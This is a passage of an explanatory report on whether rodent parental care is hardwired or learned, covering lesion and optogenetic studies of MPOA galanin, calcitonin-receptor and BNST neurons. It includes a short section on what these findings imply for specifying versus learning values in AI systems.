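# Hardwired and learned caring behaviour in rodents, and what it implies for AI values

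## What counts as caring, hardwired and learned

Caring behaviour in mice, rats, voles and other rodents means feeding, warming, cleaning and protecting other animals. Newborn pups receive most of this care and would die without it. Some species also form lasting bonds with a mate, and rats and mice will groom or free a companion in distress. Since Darwin's day, biologists have disagreed about how much of this behaviour animals inherit and how much they learn. Rodents allow unusually direct tests, because experimenters can destroy the brain circuits for care, switch them on, record from them, or breed animals in which they differ. The question now also interests people who work on artificial intelligence (AI), who want to know whether a machine could come to care about people through learning alone.

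### Caring for pups, ignoring them, killing them

A mother mouse or rat cares for her litter in four ways that an observer can score. She builds a nest, carries stray pups back to it in her mouth, licks them, and crouches over them with an arched back while they suckle. Carrying strays back, or pup retrieval, is the usual laboratory measure, according to *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice* (Miyamichi, 2024). It is convenient but captures only one of these behaviours. When a Harvard team manipulated one bundle of nerve fibres in mice, grooming changed but retrieval did not, according to Scientific American's *A Command Center in the Mammalian Brain Orchestrates Parenting Behaviors*. An animal that doesn't retrieve its pups may therefore still care for them in other ways.

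Adults that do not care for a pup either avoid it or attack it. Males may have evolved to kill pups because lactation suppresses a mother's reproductive cycle, so a male that kills another male's litter can mate with her sooner. Killings are easy to overcount because adults also eat pups that have died of other causes. *All the Pups We Cannot See* analysed video of 950 births in laboratory mouse cages and found only seven clear cases of an adult killing a pup, with another 13 probable cases.

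How a pup is treated depends heavily on which mouse finds it. *Antagonistic circuits mediating infanticide and maternal care in female mice* (Mei, Yan and colleagues, 2023) notes that mothers are dedicated carers, whereas wild females that have never bred often kill pups. Reports on virgin females of laboratory strains differ. In Harvard Magazine's *Harvard's Catherine Dulac and her team locate neurons tied to parental behavior* (2015), the neuroscientist Catherine Dulac describes a female that has never met a male or a pup but immediately builds a nest, gathers the pups, grooms them and crouches over them. Other laboratories have found less consistent care. In *Impaired experience-dependent maternal care in presynaptic active zone protein CAST-deficient dams*, four of eight normal virgins retrieved all three pups on the first day, and six of eight did so on the second. In *Social and maternal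 behavior in mesoderm specific transcript (Mest)-deficient mice*, every normal virgin sniffed the pups, but fewer than a third retrieved even one.

Some virgin females initially avoid pups. In *Neural circuit plasticity transforms infant neglect into maternal care*, experimenters kept females away from mothers and litters after weaning, then let them choose between a chamber with pups and a chamber with an unfamiliar object. On average, the females preferred the object. A single session of two to three hours in a cage with a nursing mother and her litter shifted their preference substantially towards the pups. These experiments differ in strain, housing and test, and choosing a chamber is different from picking up a pup. Even so, the textbook claim that virgin female mice care for pups spontaneously seems to hold in only some colonies.

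Virgin males are more consistent, and hardly any of them care for pups. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paternal behavior is controlled by preoptic Trpc5 neurons*, found that about 39 per cent attacked pups and 56 per cent ignored them. The team then housed the males with females until three days after the females gave birth. When tested again with pups they had not fathered, all the males retrieved them. A smaller comparison in *Brain aromatase and its relationship with parental experience and behavior in male mice* had much the same result. Three of eight inexperienced males were aggressive and the rest ignored the pups, while 21 of 24 fathers retrieved pups and none attacked.

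Virgin rats of both sexes, by contrast, tend to avoid pups, and most will care for them only after days of continuous company, a process called sensitisation. *Activation of the tail of the ventral tegmental area in response to pup predicting cues in maternal rats* summarises earlier work in which this typically took females six to eight days. *Roadmap for maternal behavior research in domestic dogs* gives a range from about one day in 20-day-old females to seven days in adult males. Sensitisation also depends on how the rats are exposed to pups. In the classic experiments, researchers swapped in fresh young pups every day. Virgins that instead lived alongside one growing litter from its birth still showed no maternal behaviour when tested eight or nine days later.

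Prairie voles, which form pairs and raise young together, nearly reverse the mouse pattern. Fathers do everything but nurse, and about 60 per cent of sexually naive males care for a strange pup at first meeting, as *Transcriptomic analysis of paternal behaviors in prairie voles* reports. Adult virgin females, however, often neglect or kill pups unless they have stayed with their parents into adulthood, according to *Vasopressinergic Neurocircuitry Regulating Social Attachment in a Monogamous Species*. A finding about "rodents" is therefore usually about one sex of one species at one stage of life.

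### The brain regions and the tools

Five parts of the brain come up repeatedly in this report. The medial preoptic area (MPOA), a small region at the front of the hypothalamus, is central to parental care in mammals and is also involved in mating, sleep and body temperature. The bed nucleus of the stria terminalis (BNST), next to the MPOA, receives information about smells and contains cells that promote attacks on pups. The ventral tegmental area (VTA), in the midbrain, is a source of dopamine, a chemical messenger closely tied to reward. The VTA and its main target, the nucleus accumbens, form the core of the brain's reward pathway. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, processes the sound of pup calls and adjusts behaviour to experience, among other things.

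Researchers name cells in the MPOA after molecules they contain. Galanin neurons make a signalling molecule called galanin, and Esr1 neurons carry a receptor for the hormone oestrogen. Jamieson and Kohl (2026) write in *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* that roughly 80 per cent of galanin neurons are also Esr1 neurons. The galanin group contains only about 6,000 of the roughly 100 million cells in a mouse brain.

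The oldest way to find out what such cells do is to make a lesion, which means destroying a region or cell type and seeing which behaviour disappears. In optogenetics, experimenters give chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein, then switch them on or off with light. Chemogenetics does the same with an added receptor and a drug that acts only on that receptor, which is slower but leaves the animal free of cables. A knockout is an animal in which one gene no longer works. To record activity, researchers often fill neurons with a protein that glows more brightly when the cells are active, and watch the glow while the animal meets a pup. Cross-fostering, the simplest of these tools, gives newborns to another mother to separate the effects of birth from those of rearing.

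### Four meanings of "innate"

Whether care is hardwired depends on what the word means, and its near-synonym "innate" is ambiguous. The biologist Patrick Bateson counted at least six meanings in 1991. He and the philosopher Matteo Mameli later collected 26 candidate definitions and thought eight of them worth keeping, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) recounts. Four meanings matter for rodents: a behaviour may appear without the relevant experience, be typical of the species, differ between individuals because their genes differ, or resist change once it has developed.

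These properties can occur separately. Some virgin male mice attack pups without any practice, and may never have met a pup as adults, so the attack is innate in the sense that it needs no experience of pups. It isn't typical, since more than half the males in the experiment by Li and colleagues ignored the pups. Genes can explain very little of the difference between the males that attacked and those that ignored the pups, because the mice came from an inbred strain and were almost genetically identical. Nor is the behaviour resistant to change, since it had disappeared in every male within days of his becoming a father.

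People, including scientists, still confuse these senses. In questionnaires about birdsong, both experts and lay people tended to call a song innate if it had any one of several features, such as being common to the species or unaffected by upbringing. The samples of scientists were small, but the habit matters because people then take evidence for one property as evidence for the rest. The Harvard work on galanin neurons shows how this can happen. Dulac spoke in Scientific American of an "instinctive or genetically programmed aspect" to the drive to care, and Johannes Kohl, then in her laboratory, thought such behaviours were unlikely to depend on trial and error. Kohl's 2026 review with Jamieson stresses how much the same circuits change over a lifetime, which conflicts with the earlier statements only if "programmed" has to mean "fixed".

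From now on, this report uses "hardwired" and "innate" in the first sense, for behaviour that develops without the experience an animal would need to learn it. The standard test is the deprivation experiment, which rears an animal without some experience and checks whether the behaviour still appears. In 1953 the psychologist Daniel Lehrman pointed out that this can show only that the missing experience was unnecessary. The experiences the animal did have may still have mattered. A virgin mouse that has never cared for a pup, for example, has still had a mother and, usually, siblings. *Dynamic duos* notes that prairie voles raised by a single mother later show less "spontaneous" care of unfamiliar pups, so upbringing can affect care even when nobody has taught the animal to care or not to care.

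### Four questions in place of one

The question "Is caring hardwired?" is too broad to test. It contains four narrower questions, and their answers can differ for the same animal.

1. Is the action present without practice? A female that carries her first pup to the nest has the movement already, even if she gets better at it. For *Neuronal Properties in the Lateral Habenula and Adult–Newborn Interactions in Virgin Female and Male Mice*, experimenters offered 11 virgin females seven pups in succession, and the females retrieved more often and more quickly as the series went on.
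2. Is the motivation present? An animal may be able to retrieve and have no wish to. One way to measure the wish is to make the animal work: female rats will press a lever to get pups, in some tests more often than they press for cocaine.
3. Is the response to the cue present? Pups smell, squeak and feel a certain way, and an adult might respond to any of these from the start or come to do so later. Distress calls, for instance, can repel a virgin female mouse.
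4. Does the animal care about a particular individual? The mouse fathers that retrieved strangers' pups evidently did not need their own. A ewe, by contrast, forms a memory of her own lamb's smell in the hours after birth, and a pair-bonded prairie vole prefers its mate to a stranger.

Unlike the other three questions, the fourth can be partly answered without an experiment. No genome can contain a description of one particular lamb or mate, so an animal that singles out an individual must get that information from experience. It might still inherit a readiness to form the attachment, or a rule about when to form one.

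### Learning, growing up and hormones

A behaviour can appear late, or only after some event, without being learned. The philosopher André Ariew makes the general point in *Innateness* using cuts and scratches, which an animal acquires but does not learn. Two other kinds of change are especially easy to mistake for learning in studies of care.

Maturation and hormonal change can both bring on caring without practice. Maturation is development that unfolds on its own timetable. Young laboratory mice begin to care for pups abruptly between their 14th and 15th days of life, with or without earlier social experience. Hormones change over the weeks of pregnancy, and by the end a female cares for pups as well as a mother does, before she has had a litter to practise on. Fathers are harder to classify. Papers often call their switch from attack to care "experience-dependent", and in a sense it is,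 because it follows mating and life with a pregnant female, but neither experience teaches a male how to handle young. Expectant males already become less likely to kill pups as the birth approaches, before they have met their own, according to *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals*.

A useful sign of learning is that the resulting change reflects the content of the experience. An animal has learned if it responds to one kind of call because it heard that call near pups, but not if any rise in a certain hormone would have produced the same change. Sensitisation in rats is hard to classify this way. It works in females without ovaries, which rules out ovarian hormones as the cause. Days of exposure to pups might teach a rat that they are worth having, or might only reduce a fear that was suppressing an existing motive. *Roadmap for maternal behavior research in domestic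 dogs* leans towards the second reading because rats of both sexes and nearly all ages can become maternal this way.

### "Necessary" and "sufficient"

Neuroscientists call a group of cells necessary for a behaviour if silencing or destroying the cells stops it, and sufficient if switching them on produces it. Both terms are stronger than the experiments justify. Grace Lindsay argues in The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study* that sufficiency is always conditional. Cells that are "sufficient" for a mouse's cry still need lungs and vocal cords, and the rest of the brain must be in a suitable state, which the experimenter seldom knows in full. Similarly, if switching on cells with light makes a virgin male groom a pup, the rest of his brain must already have been ready for grooming.

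Whether a brain region appears necessary for a behaviour also depends on how researchers disable it. Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* describes rats that had learned to press a lever in a set way. When the neuroscientist Bence Ölveczky temporarily shut off part of the motor cortex with a drug, the rats could no longer do it. When he permanently destroyed the same area in one of them, the rat pressed the lever correctly ten days later, without having practised in between. Suddenly shutting off one region can disrupt others that depend on its steady input, so the temporary method may exaggerate the region's role. Permanent damage may understate it, because the rest of the brain has days to adjust.

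Neither result shows whether a behaviour is hardwired or learned. Female mice need the left auditory cortex to recognise pup calls, but experience strongly shapes how that cortex responds to them. A circuit can therefore be necessary for a learned behaviour. To tell whether a behaviour is hardwired, we need to know what the animal had encountered before the test, so the manipulations are most informative in animals whose history the experimenter controlled.

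### Why people who build AI ask

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019), observed that colts walk within hours of birth and spiders hatch ready to hunt, too early for learning to explain it, and concluded that much of animal behaviour is innate. Just as care for pups could be innate or learned, designers of AI systems can specify values or have the system learn them. Many systems learn through a reward function, a rule that scores how good each outcome is for the learner, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. This rule is distinct from what the learner comes to value, just as a rat's pleasure in contact with pups is distinct from the attachment that may grow out of it. A value is specified if designers write it down in advance, in the reward function or in direct instructions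 for behaviour, and learned if the system forms it from experience, for example from people's choices and corrections. The two approaches can be combined, and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has proposed that the brain combines them, with a Learning Subsystem that starts from scratch and a Steering Subsystem whose logic is set by the genome. If a mouse needs a specific inherited drive to care for anyone, designers have some reason to doubt that general learning alone will produce concern for people. But if that drive can be crude, with the rest learned from experience, the part designers would have to write by hand might be small.

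## Removing parts of the circuit: what lesions take away and what they release

In the 1970s Michael Numan destroyed the MPOA in female rats to test whether they could still care for pups. Miyamichi credits this work with establishing the region's critical role in maternal behaviour. Jamieson and Kohl report that rats in the early lesion studies stopped retrieving pups, grooming them and building nests. The rats still moved and perceived their surroundings without obvious difficulty, so they had not stopped simply because they couldn't move or notice a pup. *Neuroendocrine Regulation and Neural Circuitry of Parenthood*, a review, reports that behaviour involved in feeding also survived.

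A rat that leaves her pups scattered after an MPOA lesion may not have lost something specific to care, even if she can still walk and eat, because the MPOA has many other functions. Tsuneoka and Funato (2021), in *Cellular Composition of the Preoptic Area Regulating Sleep, Parental, and Sexual Behavior*, describe rats that slept less deeply and had a higher body temperature after a lesion there, and either change might make an animal a worse mother. The mouse MPOA also contains at least 66 types of cell, and a lesion of the whole region destroys them indiscriminately. The review *Parenting* points out that every region that lesions have linked to parenting also matters for other behaviour. To learn whether any cells are specific to care, researchers needed more selective lesions.

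Kumi Kuroda's team at RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, began by narrowing down which part of the MPOA mice need for caring behaviour. They found that mothers, fathers and non-parents all depend on one patch in the centre of the rear MPOA, which they called the central MPOA. The patch has a left and a right half, and damaging only one has mild effects, according to Shinozuka, Yano-Nashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *A calcitonin receptor-expressing subregion of the medial preoptic area*.

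### Killing galanin neurons

Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014), in *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour*, targeted a type of cell instead of an area of tissue. They let mice care for pups, then looked for a gene that marked the MPOA cells active at the time. Galanin was the best marker they tried, but it was imperfect. In virgin females, 38 per cent of the active cells made galanin, and only about a quarter of the galanin cells were active.

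The team then injected the MPOA with a virus carrying the gene for part of diphtheria toxin. In the mouse strain they used, only galanin cells could switch the gene on, so the toxin spared neighbouring cells. It killed about 60 per cent of the galanin cells on average. Littermates whose cells could not switch the gene on had the same injection and served as controls. The results below are for mice that lost more than half their galanin cells.

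| Mice | Lesioned / controls | Care of pups | Attacks by lesioned mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virgin females | 15 / 15 | Less retrieving, crouching and nest building than controls | A "significant fraction" attacked |
| Mothers | 8 / 8 | Most failed to retrieve; controls retrieved all four pups | None |
| Fathers | 14 / 12 | 14 per cent cared for pups, against 75 per cent of controls | None |

Later accounts of this experiment are often unclear about which mice attacked. Tsuneoka and Funato, for instance, list "enhanced infanticide" as a result of killing the cells, without giving the mice's sex or stage of life. In the original experiment, attacks increased only among virgin females, while mothers and fathers neglected the pups without harming them. Wu and colleagues infer that galanin neurons both promote care and inhibit attack in virgin females, and that mating adds a separate inhibition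 that persists after the galanin neurons are killed. So losing the motive to care does not necessarily make a mouse dangerous to pups.

Two further results make it unlikely that the surgery did general harm. First, when the team killed nearly as many MPOA cells of another type, which contain an enzyme used to make dopamine, fathers cared for pups as before. Second, virgin females that lost few galanin cells still cared for pups, and across 23 females, those with more surviving cells tended to spend more time on care (a moderate correlation of 0.46). The correlation among 15 fathers was weaker (0.34) and could have been due to chance. The galanin cells also contribute to mating. Fathers without them moved and fought other males normally, but were slower to mount females and spent less time doing so.

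### Silencing calcitonin-receptor neurons

To find a better marker within the central MPOA, Kuroda's team compared 20 genes in mice that had just cared for pups. The gene for the calcitonin receptor overlapped most with the active cells. RIKEN's *Why moms take risks to protect their infants* (2021) reports that when the team silenced the neurons that carry this receptor, virgin females left pups scattered around the cage, and they still did so after mating and giving birth. Nursing and nest building were also impaired. About 80 per cent of the offspring did not survive, according to KAKEN's *2021 Fiscal Year Final Research Report*, a summary of the project in Japan's database of research grants. The mothers' general health, mating and delivery were normal.

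A second experiment reduced the amount of the receptor but left the neurons working. The team placed pups on the arms of a raised maze, which mice find unpleasant and somewhat frightening. Virgin females that retrieved pups in their home cage would not do so on the maze, whereas mothers always did. Mothers with about half the usual amount of receptor hesitated and took much longer. They could still retrieve pups, so they had lost some of their willingness to take a risk for them. Levels of the receptor rise about eightfold in mothers, which may help explain why mothers retrieved pups on the maze and virgins did not.

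The Harvard and RIKEN teams removed overlapping parts of a larger group of cells, and care collapsed in both cases. Jamieson and Kohl report that only about 20 per cent of calcitonin-receptor neurons in mothers' MPOAs make galanin, while 70 to 85 per cent carry the oestrogen receptor that defines Esr1 neurons. More recent work, such as *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting*, concentrates on cells that carry both the galanin and calcitonin-receptor markers. The lesion results fit a circuit in which several kinds of cell have to work together better than they fit one with a single "care cell".

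Cells elsewhere in the hypothalamus affect some caring acts more than others. Orikasa (2021), in *Neural Contributions of the Hypothalamus to Parental Behaviour*, describes mice bred to lack neurons that make melanin-concentrating hormone, a molecule also involved in sleep and energy use. The females crouched over pups less than controls did and fewer of their young survived, but they retrieved pups about as well as controls. They were also more active overall, so restlessness may explain some of the reduced crouching.

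### Lesions that stop attacks

Damage to other parts of the circuit makes some animals kinder to pups. The clearest case involves the vomeronasal organ, a structure in the nose that detects chemicals when an animal touches another with its snout. When Kashiko Tachikawa and her colleagues removed this organ from virgin male mice, the males stopped attacking pups and cared for them instead (Society for Neuroscience, 2013). Removing it from fathers did not change their care.

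Wu and colleagues got a similar result by disabling *Trpc2*, a gene the organ needs to send its signals. They gave each virgin male four unrelated pups. The 11 knockout males attacked far less often than 17 littermates with a working copy of the gene, and a large fraction of them cared for the pups. As a group, they retrieved pups sooner, built more nest and spent longer crouching and grooming. They were still less parental than females with the same mutation.

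Signals from the vomeronasal organ travel to the medial amygdala, which also receives ordinary smells, and then to the BNST and hypothalamus. In male rats that would otherwise kill pups, destroying the medial amygdala brings out parental care, according to Jamieson and Kohl. In virgin male mice, destroying the rhomboid nucleus, a small part of the BNST, reduces killing. But BNST lesions in rat mothers disrupt retrieval and other care, so the location within the BNST matters. The circuit model in *Parenting* explains the amygdala result by proposing that the medial amygdala inhibits the MPOA directly and also activates regions that produce aversion to pups. Destroying the medial amygdala would remove that inhibition and allow the MPOA to respond to pups.

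We learn more about inheritance from these experiments than from lesions that abolish care, because destroying tissue cannot teach a male to carry a pup or build a nest around it. If he does these things soon after losing a sense organ, most of what he needed must already have been in his brain. Brain activity supports this. Wu and colleagues found that the MPOA became active in knockout males that cared for pups, as it did in fathers and caring females, but not in ordinary virgin males that attacked. Dulac, who led the laboratory, told Harvard Magazine that the male brain has circuits for parental behaviour that are "normally repressed".

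Males without vomeronasal signals mount other males as well as females, which suggests that they misjudge whom they have met. Misjudging a pup in this way could explain why a male leaves it alone, but it is a poor explanation of why he would gather four pups into a nest and crouch over them. For the same reason, the amygdala lesions in rats are better evidence of a hidden capacity for care than the BNST lesions in mice, which are reported only to reduce killing.

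Another objection to the knockout is that a mouse without vomeronasal signals all its life might have developed an unusual brain. Tachikawa's males were born with the vomeronasal organ and had it surgically removed, so abnormal development is unlikely to explain their care. Care can also appear in virgin males without a lesion. Orikasa and colleagues induced it in both sexes by keeping mice alone for a very long time. It is unclear why isolation has this effect, particularly as it makes male mice more aggressive towards other adults.

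### The same region in marmosets

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mice and rats, so the findings could be peculiar to rodents. Shinozuka and colleagues tested the idea in common marmosets, small monkeys whose infants ride almost continuously on their parents and older siblings for the first three weeks. They first located the marmoset counterpart of the central MPOA by looking for cells with the calcitonin receptor. In an animal that had just cared for an infant, 29 per cent of these cells were active, compared with 4 per cent in one that had not. Because they compared only one animal in each condition, they could use the result only to decide which area to investigate.

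The team then injected a toxin that kills nerve cells but spares fibres passing through the area. Six older siblings received it in the central MPOA and six in the posterior septum, a nearby region that the needle had to cross to reach the MPOA. To compare each animal with itself, the team tested its care of infants in the ten days before surgery and again a few days after. In the MPOA group, the lesions destroyed an average of 68 per cent of the central MPOA, with a range of 37 to 94 per cent.

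Marmoset siblings with central MPOA lesions carried infants much less, both in the family cage and when tested alone with one infant. They also pushed infants off sooner and more often, by biting them or rubbing them against the cage. Yet they went to a crying infant and picked it up about as quickly as before. They had mainly lost their tolerance for carrying a heavy infant, whereas mice with a silenced central MPOA are slow to retrieve pups. Lesions of the septum had weaker and less consistent effects in the marmosets.

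Shinozuka and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. Cells that control approach may lie slightly to the side of the lesions. Alternatively, a marmoset may fetch a screaming infant partly to stop the noise, using another region such as the amygdala. The experiment also had only six animals per group, and several had undergone earlier brain injections that failed to change their behaviour. The toxin killed all kinds of cell in the area, so the calcitonin-receptor neurons may not have been the ones that mattered. Still, the experiment shows that the region matters for care in a primate too, and in siblings who are not parents.

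The lesion experiment cannot show that marmosets care for infants without learning. The siblings had handled infants for days before the operation, and intact siblings in the same study were slow to retrieve infants at first but improved markedly after the first week.

### From necessary to innate

The rodent lesion studies have the same problem. If female rats had to learn from experience that pups are worth having, and the MPOA stored what they learned, Numan's lesions would still have abolished care.

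Wu and colleagues injected future mothers and fathers about a week before pairing them with a mate, so the toxin cannot have erased anything these mice learned as parents. But it might have stopped them from learning to care for pups. If an animal had to learn this, it would need both the cells that do the learning and the cells that store the result, and losing either would leave it indifferent to pups.

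The argument also needs evidence from intact animals with no experience of parenthood. If intact virgin females care for pups in their first half-hour together, but virgins lacking certain cells do not, those cells support something that did not need practice as a mother. This reasoning depends on how reliably intact virgins care for pups, which varies between colonies. In the galanin experiment, the control virgins were less maternal than virgins of another strain in the same laboratory.

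Male and female mice have similar proportions of galanin cells in the MPOA, and fathers depend on these cells to care for pups, as mothers do. Since males are never pregnant and never nurse, this is evidence that those experiences do not build the circuit. Fatherhood is not necessary either, because males without vomeronasal signals care for pups without having become fathers.

Social experience is better understood as lifting a block on a male mouse's existing capacity to care for pups than as teaching him how. An ordinary male usually needs to mate and live with a female before he will care for pups, but a virgin male can do so without that experience if he has lost his vomeronasal organ. *Distinct preoptic-BST nuclei dissociate paternal and infanticidal behavior in mice* (Tsuneoka, Tokita and colleagues, 2015) opens by stating that paternal behaviour "is not innate but arises through social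 experience". In this report's sense of the word, however, much of a male mouse's care is innate even though its appearance depends on experience. One caveat is that all these males had themselves been reared by a mother.

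## Switching cells on: what stimulation produces

Killing galanin neurons shows only what a mouse loses without them. To find out what the neurons can cause, Wu and colleagues also activated them in virgin male mice that attacked pups.

### Galanin neurons in males that attack

The team used optogenetics to stimulate the galanin neurons of the MPOA, about 60 per cent of which made the light-sensitive protein. The light came on whenever a male touched a pup with his snout. Control males had the same injection and light, but their neurons could not make the protein.

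Six males attacked pups in 18 of 19 trials with the light off, but in 2 of 18 with it on. With the light on, they also groomed them often and at length, which control males did not do, so they were not just avoiding the pups.

Grooming was the only caring act the light produced. The males did not retrieve pups, build a nest or crouch, although killing these neurons impairs all of those acts. (Orikasa's review lists retrieval among the light's effects, but Wu and colleagues did not find it.) In fathers, who already cared for pups, the light increased grooming but reduced crouching.

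One possible reason is that other acts need further groups of cells to be active at the same time. Another is that the light activated the wrong mixture of cells. When fathers care for pups naturally, about 17 per cent of their galanin neurons show a chemical trace of recent activity. Under the light, 34 per cent did, and the virus had entered neurons that respond during care at a similar rate to neurons that don't. The light also changed behaviour unrelated to pups, making males move around more and fight other males less, though they mated as usual.

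### One output at a time

Galanin neurons send fibres to about 20 brain regions. In *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, Kohl, Babayan and colleagues (2018) tested whether the same neurons reach all these regions. They injected dyes of two colours into pairs of regions. The dyes travel back along the fibres, so a neuron that reached both regions would contain both colours, but few neurons did. Neurons that reached different regions also sat in largely separate zones of the MPOA.

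These groups were not equally active during care. In females that had just looked after pups, more than half of the neurons that send fibres to the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region that helps turn instincts into movements, had been active. Fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons that send fibres to another part of the hypothalamus had been active.

To switch on a single output of the galanin neurons, the team placed the optical fibre above one of the brain areas they project to, so the light reached only the nerve endings there. They stimulated the endings in virgin females and virgin males, with roughly ten animals per group, and used light to silence them in other virgin females. To measure an animal's effort to reach pups separately from how it treated them, they put a barrier across the cage and counted how often the mouse climbed over it to the pups.

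| Target of the fibres | Effect of switching them on | Effect of silencing them |
|---|---|---|
| Periaqueductal grey | More grooming and sniffing of pups, fewer attacks by males, no change in barrier crossing | Less grooming and sniffing of pups |
| VTA | More barrier crossing, no change in treatment of pups | Less barrier crossing |
| Medial amygdala | Less fighting between males; females sniffed a male intruder less; almost no change towards pups | No effect on interest in an intruder |

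When light stimulated the fibres to the VTA, virgin males climbed the barrier more often, but then attacked the pups on the other side. An animal that works to reach a pup therefore may not want to care for it. Kohl and colleagues argue that in natural conditions these fibres are active only during parental behaviour, so the extra drive would normally serve care. Their recordings support this only weakly. The neurons that send these fibres showed no significant change in activity during care, and only four of 12 mice had even a weak response, which came when they entered the nest.

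The grooming pathway seems to work by silencing cells in the periaqueductal grey that suppress grooming. About 90 per cent of galanin neurons inhibit the cells they contact, and the cells they contact in this region are themselves inhibitory. This fits earlier work showing that a drug that blocks inhibition in the periaqueductal grey also increases licking of pups.

The fibres to the medial amygdala are active during most acts of care, and appear to make other adults less distracting. Kohl and colleagues also traced a fourth output, to hypothalamic cells that release hormones such as oxytocin and vasopressin, but did not stimulate it. They compare the arrangement to the spinal cord, where separate pools of neurons produce the successive phases of a step.

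None of these outputs made a mouse carry a pup when stimulated. Stimulating a different set of MPOA cells, the Esr1 neurons, increased retrieval in both inexperienced and nursing females, according to the review *Reproductive function and behaviors*. Silencing these neurons as a female approached a pup, or once she had begun to retrieve it, disrupted the behaviour that followed, but silencing them after she had begun to crouch had no effect. They therefore seem to matter for making contact and carrying, and much less for staying on the nest. Other neurons can also trigger crouching. Orikasa describes an experiment in which using light to stimulate neurons that make melanin-concentrating hormone increased crouching over pups but not licking.

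### Two populations that inhibit each other

Stimulation can also make females attack pups. Mei and colleagues studied Esr1 neurons in the BNST of Rockland-Swiss mice, whose virgin females are unusually prone to kill pups. These neurons became active when a female investigated a pup with hostility or attacked it, whereas Esr1 neurons in the MPOA became active when she retrieved one. Stimulating the BNST neurons with light made females that had not been killing pups attack them. A review, *Estrogen Receptor Alpha–Expressing Neurons in Bed Nucleus of the Stria Terminalis*, reports that the stimulation also suppressed mothering in nursing females, and that mothering returned when the light went off. Mothers evidently keep a working circuit for attack, much as virgin males have a hidden capacity for care.

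The two populations inhibit each other directly. When the team stimulated the endings of BNST neurons, most Esr1 neurons in the MPOA received an inhibitory current, and the same held in the other direction. Miyamichi describes how the team then tested each connection in behaving females. Switching on the fibres from the MPOA to the BNST prevented attacks on pups, and silencing them led to attacks. Switching on the fibres from the BNST to the MPOA caused attacks, and silencing them prevented attacks.

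Simple arithmetic shows why this arrangement can turn a slight change into a complete reversal of behaviour. Suppose that each population fires at a rate equal to the drive it receives minus 0.8 times the firing of its rival. Give the care neurons a drive of 10 and the attack neurons a drive of 9. If C is the firing of the care neurons and A that of the attack neurons, then:

C = 10 − 0.8A and A = 9 − 0.8C

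The solution is about 7.8 for C and 2.8 for A. The care neurons receive only 11 per cent more drive but fire almost three times as much, because each reduction in the attack neurons' firing lets the care neurons fire more and inhibit them further. Swapping the two drives swaps the firing rates. If the inhibition rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the weaker population falls silent. These numbers are invented and real neurons are less regular, but in any pair of populations that inhibit each other strongly, a small difference in drive produces a large difference in firing.

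Mei and colleagues found that in mothers the MPOA neurons fire more readily and the BNST neurons less readily. This may explain why, in the lesion experiments, virgin females without galanin neurons attacked pups while mothers without them only neglected pups. Losing MPOA cells should release the BNST neurons from inhibition in both groups, but in mothers those neurons are already harder to excite. The explanation is tentative because the two teams used different strains and manipulated overlapping but different sets of cells. Jamieson and Kohl report that the same two populations oppose each other in male mice.

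Ordinary hunger can also make virgin female mice neglect or attack pups, because neurons that drive feeding inhibit the MPOA. The effect depends on the ratio of the hormones progesterone and oestradiol, which changes over the reproductive cycle. Jamieson and Kohl add that virgins already accustomed to pups do not attack when deprived of food, so experience can make care less sensitive to hunger.

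*Concerted actions of distinct serotonin neurons orchestrate female pup care behavior*, by Xiao, Chen and colleagues, found that serotonin neurons with fibres to the MPOA promote care in mothers, while a separate set with fibres to the BNST suppresses contact with pups in virgin females. In *agouti integrates environmental cues to regulate paternal behaviour* (2026), living in groups raised the level of a signalling protein called Agouti in the MPOA of male mice, and males with more of it gave less care. Raising the level artificially made previously tolerant males less caring and more likely to kill pups.

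### Neurons that promote neglect and attack

A third population is in the perifornical area, another small part of the hypothalamus. In *Urocortin-3 neurons in the mouse perifornical area promote infant-directed neglect and aggression*, Autry, Wu and colleagues found it by examining virgin males that had just attacked a pup. In this area, 55 per cent of the cells that had been active made a molecule called urocortin-3. Fights between males, hunting, a mother's defence of her litter, stress and feeding did not significantly activate these neurons.

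When the team silenced the neurons in eight virgin males, fewer attacked pups and attacks took longer to begin. The males still fought adult intruders. Attacks on pups were rarer still when the males were tested again without the light, within about a day. But the males did not begin to care for the pups, whereas many virgin males that lose vomeronasal signals both stop attacking and start caring. The tests lasted only five minutes, which may have been too short for care to appear. Even so, the absence of attack should not be taken as a sign of care.

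The results of stimulating the neurons in virgin females were harder to interpret, because earlier experience with pups changed the effect. In early trials, some females first met pups with the light off and cared for them, and after that single session the light no longer stopped them from caring. The team therefore began every later experiment with the light on, followed by a session with it off and another with it on. Control females retrieved more pups, and retrieved them faster, from one session to the next. Stimulated females did worse in the third session than in either of the first two. They did not attack significantly more, although three made a threat by rattling their tails at the pups in time with the light. It is unclear why a session with the light off preserved later care when it came first but not when it came second.

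Like the galanin neurons, these neurons have different effects depending on where their fibres run. Jamieson and Kohl describe one set of fibres that reduces investigation of pups, one that makes pups repellent and one that promotes attack. Neglect and attack are therefore partly separate responses, even when the same small group of neurons can produce both.

### Weak and strong stimulation of the amygdala

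In female mice, switching on inhibitory neurons towards the rear and top of the medial amygdala promotes grooming of pups. In males, weak stimulation also promotes grooming, but strong stimulation can trigger attacks, as Jamieson and Kohl report. The effect on retrieval and crouching is smaller than on grooming, according to Orikasa.

A mixture of cells could explain this. The male medial amygdala contains some neurons associated with caring for pups and others associated with fighting between males, and strong light might activate cells that weak light does not. Alternatively, the regions that receive the signal may respond differently to low and high rates of firing. Either way, testing only strong light would have made these cells look like a centre for infanticide in males. The findings also complicate the lesion result in male rats, where destroying the medial amygdala brought out care,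 because the region cannot be only a source of hostility to pups if part of it can promote grooming.

### A pathway that exists before practice

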